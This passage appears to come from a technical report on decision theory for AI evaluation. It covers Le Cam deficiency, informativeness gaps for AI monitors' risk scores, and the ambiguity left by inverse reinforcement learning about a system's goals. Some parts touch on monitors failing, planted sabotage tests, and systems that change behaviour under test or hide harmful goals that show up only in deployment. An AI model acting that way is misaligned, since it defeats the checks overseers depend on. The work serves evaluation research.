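The orders discussed so far give yes-or-no answers, and a tiny change to a table can reverse them. When evaluators put the alarm summary's quiet rate at 0.91 instead of 0.90, the summary no longer counted as a garbling of the record it came from. In 1964 the French mathematician Lucien Le Cam introduced a measure, the deficiency, that changes only slightly when the tables change slightly. It is the worst error left when someone uses one test to imitate another as well as possible. It also limits how much payoff a decision maker can lose by having the first test instead of the second.

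### Imitating one test with another

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. When there are finitely many results, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same result. In the constructed example, the full record's rows for the two harmful states are (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6). The distance between them is 0.5, the difference in the probability of result b.

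Now suppose someone has test G and wants to imitate test F. They apply a processing rule M to G's results, as in a garbling, and compare the outcome with F in each state. Mariucci (2016), in *Le Cam Theory on the Comparison of Statistical Models*, defines the deficiency of G relative to F as the smallest worst-state error they can achieve:

δ(G, F) = min over M of max over s of TV((GM)(·|s), F(·|s))

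The deficiency is zero exactly when F is a garbling of G. It depends on which experiment imitates the other, so the record has zero deficiency relative to the alarm summary, but not the other way round.

To imitate the record, someone with only the summary can report a after "quiet". After "alarm" they have to choose between b and c, and nothing in the alarm tells them how. The best they can do is toss a coin:

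| State (constructed example) | Full record (a, b, c) | Imitation from the summary | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: intended goal | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0 |
| 1: harmful goal | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 2: other harmful goal | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.25 |

No other rule has a smaller worst error. The summary has the same row in both harmful states, so any imitation of the record based on the summary must also have one row for both. The record's rows for those states are 0.5 apart, so any single row is at least 0.25 from one of them. The deficiency is therefore 0.25.

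The mistaken quiet rate of 0.91 is now a minor problem, because the record's deficiency relative to the mis-estimated summary is 0.00875, slightly less than the error in the table.

Linear programming can find the deficiency of any finite table. For the alarm summary, the unknowns are the six entries of M, nine limits on the absolute errors (one for each state and result) and a number t. The program minimizes t while keeping half the sum of the error limits in each state at or below t. *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) gives a similar program for errors averaged over a prior. That program adds up the absolute differences without halving them, so halving its answer gives a total variation distance.

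Mariucci notes that explicit calculations of deficiency are rare and that statisticians usually settle for upper bounds. Evaluators with long transcripts would have to do the same. Any rule for imitating the transcripts from a summary gives an upper bound, and any decision in which the summary does worse than the transcripts gives a lower bound. Upper bounds also add along a chain of summaries. If a grader's notes have a deficiency of 0.02 relative to the transcripts, and a report has a deficiency of 0.03 relative to the notes, the report's deficiency relative to the transcripts is at most 0.05.

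### From imitation error to lost payoff

By Le Cam's theorem, if all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then for any decision rule based on F, some rule based on G has an expected payoff at most δ(G, F) lower in every state. The proof reuses the imitation argument for garblings, but the imitation is now imperfect. In each state, the probability that the imitator's payoff exceeds any given level differs from the original rule's probability by at most the total variation distance. The expected payoff is the average of these probabilities over all levels from 0 to 1, so it also differs by at most that distance.

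The bound is exact, since Wang proves that the deficiency equals the largest loss over all priors and all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. For other payoffs, the bound is the deficiency multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs.

Payoffs in the constructed example range from 0 to 2, so relying on the alarm summary instead of the record can lower the expected payoff by at most 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The loss reaches this limit in the repair decision if the developer is certain that the goal is harmful and considers the two harmful goals equally likely. The expected payoff is then 1.5 with the record and 1.0 with the summary.

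With equal priors on all three states, the loss in the repair decision is only 1/3. The worst-state error does not reflect the perfect imitation in state 0. The smallest possible average error over the prior does, and it equals (0 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 1/6. Multiplying this by the payoff range of 2 gives 1/3, which is exactly the loss. By van Rooyen's version of the theorem, no decision with this prior and payoffs between 0 and 2 can lose more.

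The deploy-or-restrict decision, by contrast, loses nothing at equal priors. A large deficiency shows only that the summary is inadequate for some choice under some prior, so the summary may still be adequate for a particular choice. With the lopsided prior (0.8, 0.19, 0.01), deploy-or-restrict loses 0.035. An imitation that reports b after six alarms in seven has an average error of about 0.034 under that prior, which limits the loss in any decision with the same payoff range to 0.067. That guarantee is much more useful than 0.5, but it requires the developer to commit to the prior.

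Deficiency can also compare Liu's tests P and Q, which neither Blackwell's order nor Chen's ranks. Someone with P can imitate Q with an error of only 1/30 in each state, by reporting result 1 about 81% of the time after P's result 1 and 26% of the time after its result 2. Someone with Q cannot imitate P with an error below 13/85, or about 0.15. An evaluator who must choose a test before knowing the decision therefore risks much less by choosing P. P is worthless for the deploy-or-restrict decision at equal priors, but Q is worth little more there, so choosing P loses little even in that case.

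Evaluators may find it easier to calculate how many bits are lost than to search for the best imitation. *Unique Informations and Deficiencies* (Banerjee, Olbrich and colleagues, 2018) measures the error of an imitation by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over a fixed prior. If this average is ε bits, the loss in any decision is at most √(ε ln 2 / 2) times the payoff range. When a summary merges results, ε is at most the mutual information that the merging discards. Mutual information can therefore bound the harm done by shortening a report, although it cannot rank two separately designed tests.

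The alarm summary discards 0.19 bits at equal priors, which gives a bound of 0.51, compared with the true maximum of 1/3. The square root also makes the guarantee weak when little information is lost. Discarding one ten-thousandth of a bit could still lower the payoff by about 0.6% of its range.

### What a catastrophe does to the bound

A deficiency means little without a payoff scale. Wang points out that multiplying all the payoffs by a large enough number can make any positive gap between two tests as large as one likes. If a catastrophe has a payoff of −1,000 and the other payoffs are small by comparison, a deficiency of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 10. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 would require a deficiency below 0.0001, and evaluators would need to know the entries of their tables to about four decimal places.

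Suppose a system has one of two harmful goals with equal probability, and each goal requires a different safeguard. Choosing the wrong safeguard leads to a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000. A test points to the right safeguard 51% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. Having no test has a deficiency of only 0.01 relative to this test, but it increases the expected loss by 10.

The same one-point advantage is worth far less when only one mistake is catastrophic. Suppose deploying a system gains 2 if it has the intended goal and loses 1,000 if it has a harmful one, while restricting it yields 0. A test that correctly identifies the system's goal 51% of the time can then add at most about 0.04, whatever the prior, because its result affects the decision only when the probability of a harmful goal is near 0.2%. At that probability, the expected loss from a catastrophe is only about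 2.

Jenčová (2011), in *Comparison of quantum binary experiments*, accounts for this with a more precise bound, which multiplies the error in each state by the largest loss possible in that state instead of the largest loss overall. When the probability of a harmful goal is 0.2%, the bound is 0.01 × (0.998 × 2 + 0.002 × 1,000), which is again about 0.04. A developer who assumes a single payoff range of about 1,000 would get a bound 250 times as large.

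### Decisions with only a few actions

The deficiency covers decisions with any number of actions, but many developers choose among only two or three. The statistician Erik Torgersen studied deficiency for decisions with at most k actions, and Jenčová gives the definitions while extending them to quantum measurements. G is ε-deficient relative to F for k actions if, for every decision with k actions and losses between 0 and 1, and for every rule based on F, there is a rule based on G whose expected loss is at most ε higher in every state.

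For k = 2, Jenčová's condition is the earlier one for two-action decisions with some slack added:

Σₓ |Σₛ c(s) G(x|s)| ≥ Σᵧ |Σₛ c(s) F(y|s)| − 2ε Σₛ |c(s)| for every choice of weights c

The weights (0, 1, −1) describe a choice that depends only on which harmful goal the system has. With these weights, the left-hand side is 0 for the alarm summary. The sum for the record is 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the weights' absolute values add up to 2, so ε must be at least 0.25. Limiting the developer to two actions therefore doesn't improve the guarantee here. The deploy-or-restrict decision is safe at equal priors because of its payoffs, not its number of actions.

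In other cases the limit on the number of actions matters a great deal. Suppose a developer has a blank report instead of a test that reveals which of ten goals a system has. With two actions, the developer can toss a coin and choose the right one half the time, so the deficiency for k = 2 is 0.5. With ten possible repairs, one for each goal, a random guess is right only one time in ten, so the deficiency is 0.9. A developer who relied on the two-action figure and later acquired more repair options could lose much more than expected.

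The two-action deficiency can be zero when the full deficiency isn't. For example, the revealing test (which identifies the goal half the time) has a two-action deficiency of zero relative to the exclusion test (which always rules out one wrong goal), but a three-action deficiency of 1/6. The earlier choice between three safeguards, with payoffs of 1 and −5, attains this bound, because the loss of 1 is one sixth of the payoff range of 6. Allowing more than three actions doesn't change the deficiency, since the exclusion test has only three results.

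Considering only two-action decisions (k = 2) is enough in two cases. The first is when there are only two states. Torgersen proved that the two-action deficiency then equals the full deficiency, and *Simultaneous Reconstruction of Shuffled Histograms from a Retained Statistic* (2026) also attributes this result to him. The second is when one test is a summary of the other and the question is whether the summary loses anything. A summary that loses nothing in any two-action decision must be sufficient in the ordinary sense.

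### Risk scores that may be wrong

Everything so far assumes that decision makers know the probability table and can work out the correct posterior. In practice, an AI monitor (a program that watches another AI system for signs of harm) may report only a risk score, such as "10% likely to be harmful", and its users may treat that number as the true probability. A score is calibrated if, for example, 10% of the cases scored 10% turn out to be harmful, but many scores are not calibrated.

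Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, propose a measure for such scores called the informativeness gap. They assume that users trust the scores and choose the best action accordingly. The gap of monitor A over monitor B is the most that A's users can gain over B's users in any decision where each action's payoff differs by at most 1 between the harmful and harmless outcomes. If both monitors are calibrated, this gap is zero exactly when B is at least as good as A in Blackwell's order.

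Their formula for the gap can be simplified. Let y be 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one. For each threshold t, let S(t) be the average over all cases of t − y if the score is at most t, and of 0 otherwise. This is the expected payoff of someone who deploys whenever the score is at most t, where deploying gains t in a harmless case and costs 1 − t in a harmful one. Then

gap of A over B = 2 × max over t of [S_A(t) − S_B(t)]

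Suppose, in the constructed example with equal priors, that a monitor reports a 10% risk of a harmful goal after a quiet result and a 90% risk after an alarm, when the true probabilities are 40% and 93%. Suppose also that deploying a harmful system has a payoff of −10, so that deploying is best only if the risk is below about 15%. A user who trusts the monitor deploys after a quiet result, for an expected payoff of −2.8, when restricting would have given 0.4. Over both results, this user averages −0.93, compared with 0.67 for someone who ignores the monitor and always restricts.

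The informativeness gap reflects this problem, but deficiency does not, because changing the labels on a test's results leaves deficiency unchanged. Compared with a monitor that always reports the base rate of 67%, the faulty monitor has a gap of 0.27 in its favour and 0.30 against it, so each monitor is better for some users. If the faulty monitor instead reported the true rates of 40% and 93%, the gap against it would be zero.

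The expected calibration error, a standard measure of miscalibration, is the average distance between a monitor's score and the true frequency of harm at that score. Under the same payoff limit, trusting a monitor instead of a recalibrated version of it can reduce the expected payoff by at most twice this error. The faulty monitor has a calibration error of 0.167, so the bound is 0.33, and the actual loss is 0.30.

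Small errors in the scores can still do great damage if they fall on the wrong side of a threshold. For example, if half of all cases are harmful, a monitor might give every harmful case a score of 0.49 and every harmless case 0.51. These scores are very close to an uninformative 0.5, yet anyone who restricts systems with scores above 0.5 gets every case wrong. Someone who knew which score went with which kind of case could identify the harmful cases perfectly. Feng and colleagues use a similar example to prove that no measure can both track the gap closely and change smoothly with the scores.

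They tested the measure on four language models from 2024 and 2025, which forecast rain and Bitcoin prices. Exact rankings were rare. But when advantages of up to 0.05 were ignored, more than 80% of the pairs could be ranked or treated as equivalent, and at 0.1 nearly all could. This suggests that Blackwell's order often fails to rank forecasters because of advantages too small to matter, at least when the stakes are moderate.

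The gap was also useful when the usual measures gave conflicting rankings. In one rain forecasting task, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had a better Brier score (the average squared error of the forecasts) than Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, 0.232 against 0.252, but a slightly worse calibration error. The gap was 0.215 in Gemini's favour and 0.082 in Qwen's. Gemini's advantage was largest for users whose decision depended on whether the chance of rain exceeded 65%, and Qwen's was largest for those with a threshold of 23%. A developer who restricts systems even when the estimated risk is low should care more about performance at low thresholds than about which forecaster is better overall.

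Standard recalibration methods sometimes made the forecasts less useful. One of them, temperature scaling, adjusts a single number to make all of a model's forecasts more or less confident. After temperature scaling, at least one decision lost more than 0.05 in nearly half of the cases. Developers who recalibrate a monitor should therefore check how recalibration affects decisions as well as calibration error.

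Evaluators can apply the measure to AI monitors using only the monitors' scores and the true outcomes, without knowing how the monitors work. Halving the error in the estimated gap takes about four times as many labelled cases. For a monitor of individual actions, evaluators can create these cases by planting acts of sabotage for it to find, but the results may not apply to sabotage that a system attempts on its own. For a monitor of goals, they would again need systems with known goals. The measure also allows only two outcomes, so both harmful goals would have to be combined into one, which would hide the loss that the alarm summary causes in the repair decision.

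## What behaviour reveals about a reward function, and which uses need more

The methods described so far require a probability table for every test, which evaluators rarely have for AI goals. They can derive one if they write each candidate goal as a reward function and assume a rule by which the system acts on it, because the rule then gives the probability of each action under each goal. Some goals have identical rows in this table, so evaluators can't tell them apart however many actions they observe. Whether this matters depends on how the evaluators will use the result.

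### Reward functions, policies and inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it a numerical reward after each step. Its surroundings are usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which consists of situations, actions, and the probability that each action in each situation leads to each possible next situation. (Researchers call the situations states, but they are unrelated to the states of a decision problem.) A reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward for taking action a in situation s and arriving in situation s′. A trajectory is a sequence of such steps. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return of any policy.

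Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from a policy to a reward function. Stuart Russell described the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng formalised it in 2000, when they already noted that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The method needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour. Three models are standard:

- An optimal system takes only actions that maximise its expected return.
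- A Boltzmann-rational system takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). Q is the expected return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and β controls how strongly the system favours better actions. If β is 1 and the system chooses between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, it takes the better one 73% of the time.
- A maximum causal entropy system maximises its expected return plus a bonus for acting randomly.

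### When ambiguity does no harm

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) represents a source of data as a function f. If R is the true reward function, f(R) is everything that unlimited data from the source would reveal. Two reward functions belong to the same class if f has the same value for both, and these classes are the ambiguity of the source.

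A use of the reward is another function, g. For example, g(R) could be the policy that is optimal under R in some environment. The use tolerates the ambiguity of the source if g is constant on every class:

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

This is decision-relative sufficiency with unlimited, noiseless data. The reward function is the unknown state and f(R) is the signal. Each reward produces exactly one signal, so each row of the table has a single 1 and is otherwise 0. The decision is to name g(R), with a payoff of 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who knew R would always get 1. If the list of rewards is finite and each has positive prior probability, someone who knows only f(R) can match this exactly when g(R) is the same for all rewards that produce the same signal.

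The condition can be stricter than a decision maker needs if g(R) is the set of optimal actions. Suppose the data cannot distinguish a reward under which only action A is optimal from one under which A and B are both optimal. Then g is not constant across the two rewards, but someone who has to take a single action can take A, which is optimal under both.

Skalse and colleagues use the same condition to rank sources of data. One source is no more ambiguous than another if knowing the first source's f(R) is enough to work out what the second would reveal. For tests without randomness, this ranking is Blackwell's order.

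### What each kind of data leaves open

A convenient way to describe a class is to list the changes to a reward function that leave the data the same. Most of the results use four kinds of change.

**Potential shaping** assigns a number Φ(s) to each situation and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The additions cancel along a trajectory, except for −Φ at the starting situation, which the system cannot influence. A reward function can therefore add a bonus for approaching a target and subtract it for retreating without changing which policy is best.

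**Redistribution** changes the rewards for the possible results of an action without changing their average. If an action has two equally likely results, each with a reward of 1, the rewards can become 3 and −1. It can also change the rewards of impossible steps in any way.

**Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

**An optimality-preserving transformation** is any change to the rewards that keeps the same set of optimal actions in every situation. Formally, there must be a new value Ψ(s) for each situation s such that the expected value of R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) is at most Ψ(s), with equality exactly when action a was optimal under the original reward.

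Skalse and colleagues prove that an optimal policy determines the reward only up to optimality-preserving transformations, provided that the policy takes every optimal action with positive probability. Suppose that an optimal system always refuses to sabotage a project. The system could value refusing slightly more than sabotage or vastly more, so an evaluator can't infer from the refusals how large an incentive would change its choice. If the policy could leave out some optimal actions, the system might not even prefer to refuse, because a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

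A Boltzmann-rational policy reveals more about the reward than an optimal one, because the system's chance of making a mistake depends on how much reward it would lose. Both this policy and a maximum causal entropy policy determine the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. If we observe only trajectories rather than the whole policy, rewards in situations the system can never reach also stay unknown. With an optimal system, even more rewards may stay unknown, because it may never visit some of the situations it could reach.

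The remaining ambiguity is harmless for some uses. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. A Boltzmann-rational policy therefore reveals the whole ranking in the environment where evaluators observe it. An optimal policy reveals which policies are best but generally not how the others rank. Developers may need the whole ranking if they train a new system on the inferred reward, because training often stops before reaching an optimal policy.

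| Data, in unlimited supply | What the data leave undetermined | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? | Enough to rank all policies there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy that takes every optimal action | Optimality-preserving transformations | Yes | Generally not |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy policy | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes | Yes |
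| Noisy (Boltzmann) comparisons of parts of trajectories | Rewards of impossible steps | Yes | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of parts of trajectories | At least positive scaling and rewards of impossible steps, and more in some environments | Not always | Not always |

### Why noisy comparisons can reveal more

Developers often train language models on human comparisons, in which a person sees two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. A common model of the person's mistakes, Boltzmann noise, gives the probability of picking the second piece as 1/(1 + exp(−βd)), where d is the second piece's return minus the first's.

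Suppose that people can compare a single step with doing nothing, which has a return of 0. If they prefer the step with probability p, its reward is

R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) log [p/(1 − p)]

With β = 1, people choose a step with a reward of 1 over nothing 73% of the time, and a step with a reward of 3 about 95% of the time. Because the percentage depends on the size of the reward, unlimited comparisons reveal the exact reward of every possible step. If people never made mistakes, they would choose each step over nothing every time, and their choices would show only that both rewards are positive.

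Boltzmann noise adds information, which is consistent with Blackwell's theorem. The theorem implies that garbling a signal never adds information, but Boltzmann noise is not a garbling of the noiseless answer, because the rate of mistakes depends on the state (here, the true difference in reward). The noiseless answers are instead a garbling of the noisy frequencies, since anyone who knows the frequencies can recover the answers by checking which option people pick more than half the time.

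The benefit depends on the form of the noise. If people instead made mistakes 10% of the time regardless of the difference in reward, both steps would win 90% of their comparisons, and the frequencies would reveal only the order. If the noise is Boltzmann but β is unknown, the comparisons reveal the rewards only up to positive scaling.

When actions have uncertain results, knowing only the order of the results is sometimes not enough to find the best policy. For example, a safe action might give a reward of 1, while a gamble gives either 0 or some larger reward with equal probability. Noiseless comparisons of the results give the same order whether the larger reward is 1.5 or 3. But the gamble averages 0.75 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so the safe action is best only in the first. Asking people to compare lotteries over trajectories solves this problem, because their answers depend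 on average rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that these preferences determine the reward function except for positive scaling, the rewards of unreachable steps, and potential shaping that gives all starting situations the same potential.

### Combining sources

If two sources are incomparable, meaning neither reveals everything the other does, using both leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone. Any change to the reward that leaves the combined data the same must also leave each source's data the same, so adding a source never adds ambiguity. It removes some because, for each source, there is a change to the reward that leaves its data the same but alters the other's, and the combined data rule that change out.

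In a constructed example without discounting, the first step of a task pays 1 and the second pays 4 or 0 with equal probability. One source gives the total reward of each run, which is either 5 or 1, but a reward function that pays nothing for the first step and then 5 or 1 would give the same totals. Another source gives the average reward of each step, which is 1 for the first and 2 for the second, but a reward function that always pays 1 and then 2 would give the same averages. Of these three reward functions, only the true one fits both sources.

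Skalse and colleagues warn that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguity about the reward function when they all come from the same environment. Adding human comparisons to a record of behaviour may therefore help less than testing the system in a different environment.

### When deployment differs from the test

In another constructed example, a system chooses between a permitted and a prohibited action. In testing, the permitted action leads to outcome 1 or outcome 2 with equal probability. The prohibited action always gives a reward of 0. The system's reward function is either even, giving 1 for either outcome, or lopsided, giving 3 for outcome 1 and −1 for outcome 2. In deployment, the permitted action always leads to outcome 2.

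| Reward function (constructed example) | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Average for the permitted action in testing | The same in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lopsided | 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

An optimal system takes the permitted action in every test under either reward function. A Boltzmann-rational system with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time under either. Repeating the test any number of times would not distinguish the two reward functions, since their rows in the probability table are identical. The test data are sufficient for predicting the system's behaviour in a deployment like the test, because the prediction is the same for both rewards. They are not sufficient for the changed deployment, where a system with the lopsided reward takes the prohibited action if it is optimal, and takes the permitted action only 27% of the time if it is Boltzmann-rational.

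Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Given any true reward function and any two environments, one can choose any average reward in the second environment for each action whose outcome probabilities differ between the two. Some reward function will then have those averages in the second environment and fit the data from the first as well as the true one does. This holds for all data that redistribution leaves unchanged, including behaviour under all three standard models.

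The proof solves two equations for each action. One requires the new rewards to have the old average under the testing probabilities, and the other requires them to have the listed average under the deployment probabilities. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution. In the example, if x and y are the rewards for the two outcomes, the equations are x/2 + y/2 = 1 and y = v for any number v, so x = 2 − v.

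The theorem holds however small the change between environments is, but a smaller change requires a more extreme alternative reward function. If the probability of outcome 2 rises only from 50% to 51% in deployment, the permitted action averages −1 only if the rewards are 101 for outcome 1 and −99 for outcome 2. If evaluators have grounds to believe that all rewards lie between −5 and 5, the average can fall no lower than 0.92, and the permitted action stays the better one. Evidence that rewards are limited in this way is therefore useful, but it can't come from behaviour in the original test.

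The theorem assumes that the reward may depend on the situation that an action leads to. If it depends only on the current situation and the action, redistribution is impossible. In a single environment, researchers can use either kind of reward function, because they can replace the reward for each action with its average over the situations the action might lead to. But Skalse and Abate point out that this replacement is valid only for that environment's probabilities. Representing a goal that concerns what actions bring about, such as getting more computing resources, requires the more general kind.

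The problem in the example remains even with the simpler kind of reward, which depends only on the current situation and the action. Suppose the system receives its reward one step later, when it takes the only available action after reaching outcome 1 or 2. Potential shaping can still raise the reward after one outcome and lower it after the other without changing behaviour in testing. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, behaviour identifies rewards of this kind only up to a potential for each situation. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite sets of situations and actions.

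### Testing in more than one environment

Evaluators can remove the ambiguity in the example by adding a test in which the permitted action leads to outcome 1 only a quarter of the time. The action's average reward is still 1 with the even reward function but 0 with the lopsided one, so a Boltzmann-rational system takes it 73% of the time with the even function and 50% with the lopsided one. Together, the two tests give two equations for the two unknown rewards. Evaluators can then predict what the system would do in any deployment that involves only these outcomes and the prohibited action. The tests provide no information about the reward for a third outcome that never occurs in testing.

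Better feedback does not remove the need for varied environments. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if one environment does not exercise every feature the reward depends on, even unlimited, idealised feedback in it leaves some ambiguity about the reward. In the paper's example with two environments, a reward taught in one works in both, but a reward taught only in the other can fail in the first.

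*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose the environments. Two can be enough if they are sufficiently different. The method first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that earlier data left uncertain. In experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

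After n rounds, the loss from acting on the estimated reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, however many environments are available. In environments outside the list, the loss shrinks at the same rate, but part of it may never go away. These guarantees hold when the reward depends only on the situation and the action and is a weighted sum of known features, and when the expert follows a maximum causal entropy policy with a known amount of randomness. For an AI system with an unknown goal, knowing the right features is a strong assumption, like having a complete list of goal hypotheses.

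Researchers can also try to learn less than the exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) combines this weaker goal with varied environments. A learning agent's choices put the other player in different environments, and the agent aims only for "strategic identifiability" of that player's reward.

### When the model of behaviour is wrong

All these results depend on the behavioural model, and real behaviour won't match a simple model exactly. Skalse and Abate work out which errors in the model still lead to the right conclusions.

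Some errors are harmless. Someone who wrongly assumes that a system is Boltzmann-rational still identifies the optimal policies correctly, as long as the system takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If they are wrong only about the value of β, they also rank all policies correctly. No error of this kind is harmless for someone who assumes that the system is optimal.

Errors about the environment or the discount rate are much more serious. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. A small distance guarantees that acting on one reward instead of the other does little harm. For each of the three standard models, any error in the transition probabilities, however small, can lead to a distance of 0.5 or more. The same is true of errors in the discount rate in any environment where the choice of action matters.

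A constructed example shows why a small error in the discount rate can matter. Suppose a reward function subtracts 900 when an agent takes an action and adds 1,000 one step later. With a discount rate of 0.9, the two amounts cancel, so someone who assumes this rate could add them to any inferred reward and still fit the observed behaviour. But if the rate is actually 0.89, they sum to −10, which could easily outweigh everything else in the reward. As with the small change in the environment, the example depends on very large rewards, and a credible limit on their size would reduce the damage.

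In a simulated test, evaluators may know the true transition probabilities because they wrote the simulation, but the system acts on its own beliefs about them. If it thinks a monitor is off when the monitor is on, or that a file is fake when it is meant to look real, inference with the true probabilities uses the wrong model. A system that deliberately changes its behaviour under test fits none of the three models.

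Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that trying to learn the behavioural model along with the reward fails in a basic way. If a learning algorithm favours simple explanations and has only one stream of behaviour to learn from, its solutions will always include some degenerate pairs of a reward and a behavioural model.

Skalse and Abate also prove that under any continuous behavioural model, including Boltzmann rationality, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead to a very different inferred reward. In a constructed case with β = 1, two systems with opposite preferences behave almost identically. The one that values action A at 0.001 more than action B takes A 50.025% of the time, and the one that values B at 0.001 more than A takes A 49.975% of the time.

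The proof shows this only for rewards that are close to zero everywhere, and Skalse and Abate suggest that it would be reasonable to exclude them. How much the error matters also depends on how the inferred reward is used. Confusing the two rewards does almost no harm when predicting what this system will do next, but a new system trained to maximise the inferred reward could always take the wrong action.

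### Measuring the loss from ambiguity

The tolerance condition gives a yes-or-no answer, and adding one slightly different reward to a class can change it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead measure how much the ambiguity can cost. They start from the feasible set, which contains every reward function that fits the data. A use consists of a set of choices x and a loss L(r, x) for making choice x when the true reward is r. Their robust approach is to make the choice with the smallest worst-case loss. They call that loss the uninformativeness of the data for the use:

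uninformativeness = min over x of max over feasible r of L(r, x)

In their example, there are three actions and two feasible rewards. The first reward is 1 for action A and 0 for the other two. The second is 1 − Δ for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The optimal actions differ, so the use doesn't tolerate the ambiguity. But if Δ is 0.1, always taking A loses nothing under the first reward and only 0.1 under the second. Taking B one time in eleven lowers the worst-case loss slightly, to 1/11. (Lazzati and Metelli suggest taking A and B equally often, which would lose 0.5 under the first reward and appears to be a slip.)

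The same measure applies to the permitted and prohibited actions. Suppose a developer wants to choose the action that is better under the true reward, and only the even and lopsided rewards are feasible. If deployment is like the test, the permitted action is best under both rewards and the uninformativeness is 0. In the changed deployment, the permitted action loses 1 under the lopsided reward and the prohibited action loses 1 under the even one. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives the smallest worst-case loss, which is 1/2.

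Lazzati and Metelli also developed Rob-ReL, an algorithm that estimates how much better one given policy is than another, rather than choosing between them. It finds the largest and smallest differences in expected return that any feasible reward allows. Its estimate is the midpoint of these two differences, and its worst-case error is half the distance between them.

One test of the algorithm used a simulated three-lane road, where an imaginary person called Alice attaches different values to a ball, a square and a triangle. The algorithm had to estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left, using one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. The feasible differences ran from −0.62 to 1.02, so the estimate was the midpoint, 0.2, with a possible error of up to 0.82. The true difference was 0.39. Picking an arbitrary feasible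 reward, as most existing methods do, could have led to an error of up to 1.64.

Since the range includes zero, the six pieces of feedback do not show which policy Alice prefers. If a developer had to pick one, steering right would be the cautious choice, because it could lose at most 0.62, while steering left could lose up to 1.02. If a loss of 0.62 were too large, the developer would need more feedback.

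Someone who has a prior over the feasible rewards can minimise the average loss instead of the worst-case loss. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) similarly picks the reward in the feasible set that minimises the average error. A worst-case rule protects better against a rare, disastrous goal, but it can become useless if the feasible set includes rewards as extreme as 101 and −99.

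### How far this carries over to language models

A language model has no explicit reward function that evaluators could look up. Reinforcement learning may have used one in training, but the trained model need not pursue it. Researchers can still fit a reward function to its behaviour. *IR³* (2026) does this by comparing a model before and after training on human feedback. It assumes that training multiplied the probability of each reply by a factor proportional to exp(R/β), so the reward for a reply is

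R = β log (probability after training / probability before training) + a constant for each prompt

*IR³* tries to find a reward that explains the change in behaviour, rather than recover the reward that developers used in training. For any two models that give every reply a positive probability, some reward function of this form fits. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the model has a goal. That evidence has to come from predictions about prompts and situations that the researchers did not use for fitting.

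Experiments so far have used small models and known training rewards. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. The rewards they then inferred from the models' outputs classified text as toxic or not with accuracies of 84% and 89%. Inference can therefore recover a simple, known objective from behaviour, but many different rewards could fit one kind of text this well and still disagree on others. *Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to narrow the candidates by focusing on pairs of replies that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

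In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) kept a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single estimate, and worked with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They split their data into five batches and updated the distribution after each. A model trained with the reward inferred from the first batch learned to avoid toxic words by producing repetitive, off-topic or broken-off text. Rewards from later batches reduced toxicity about as well as the original classifier, without these failures.

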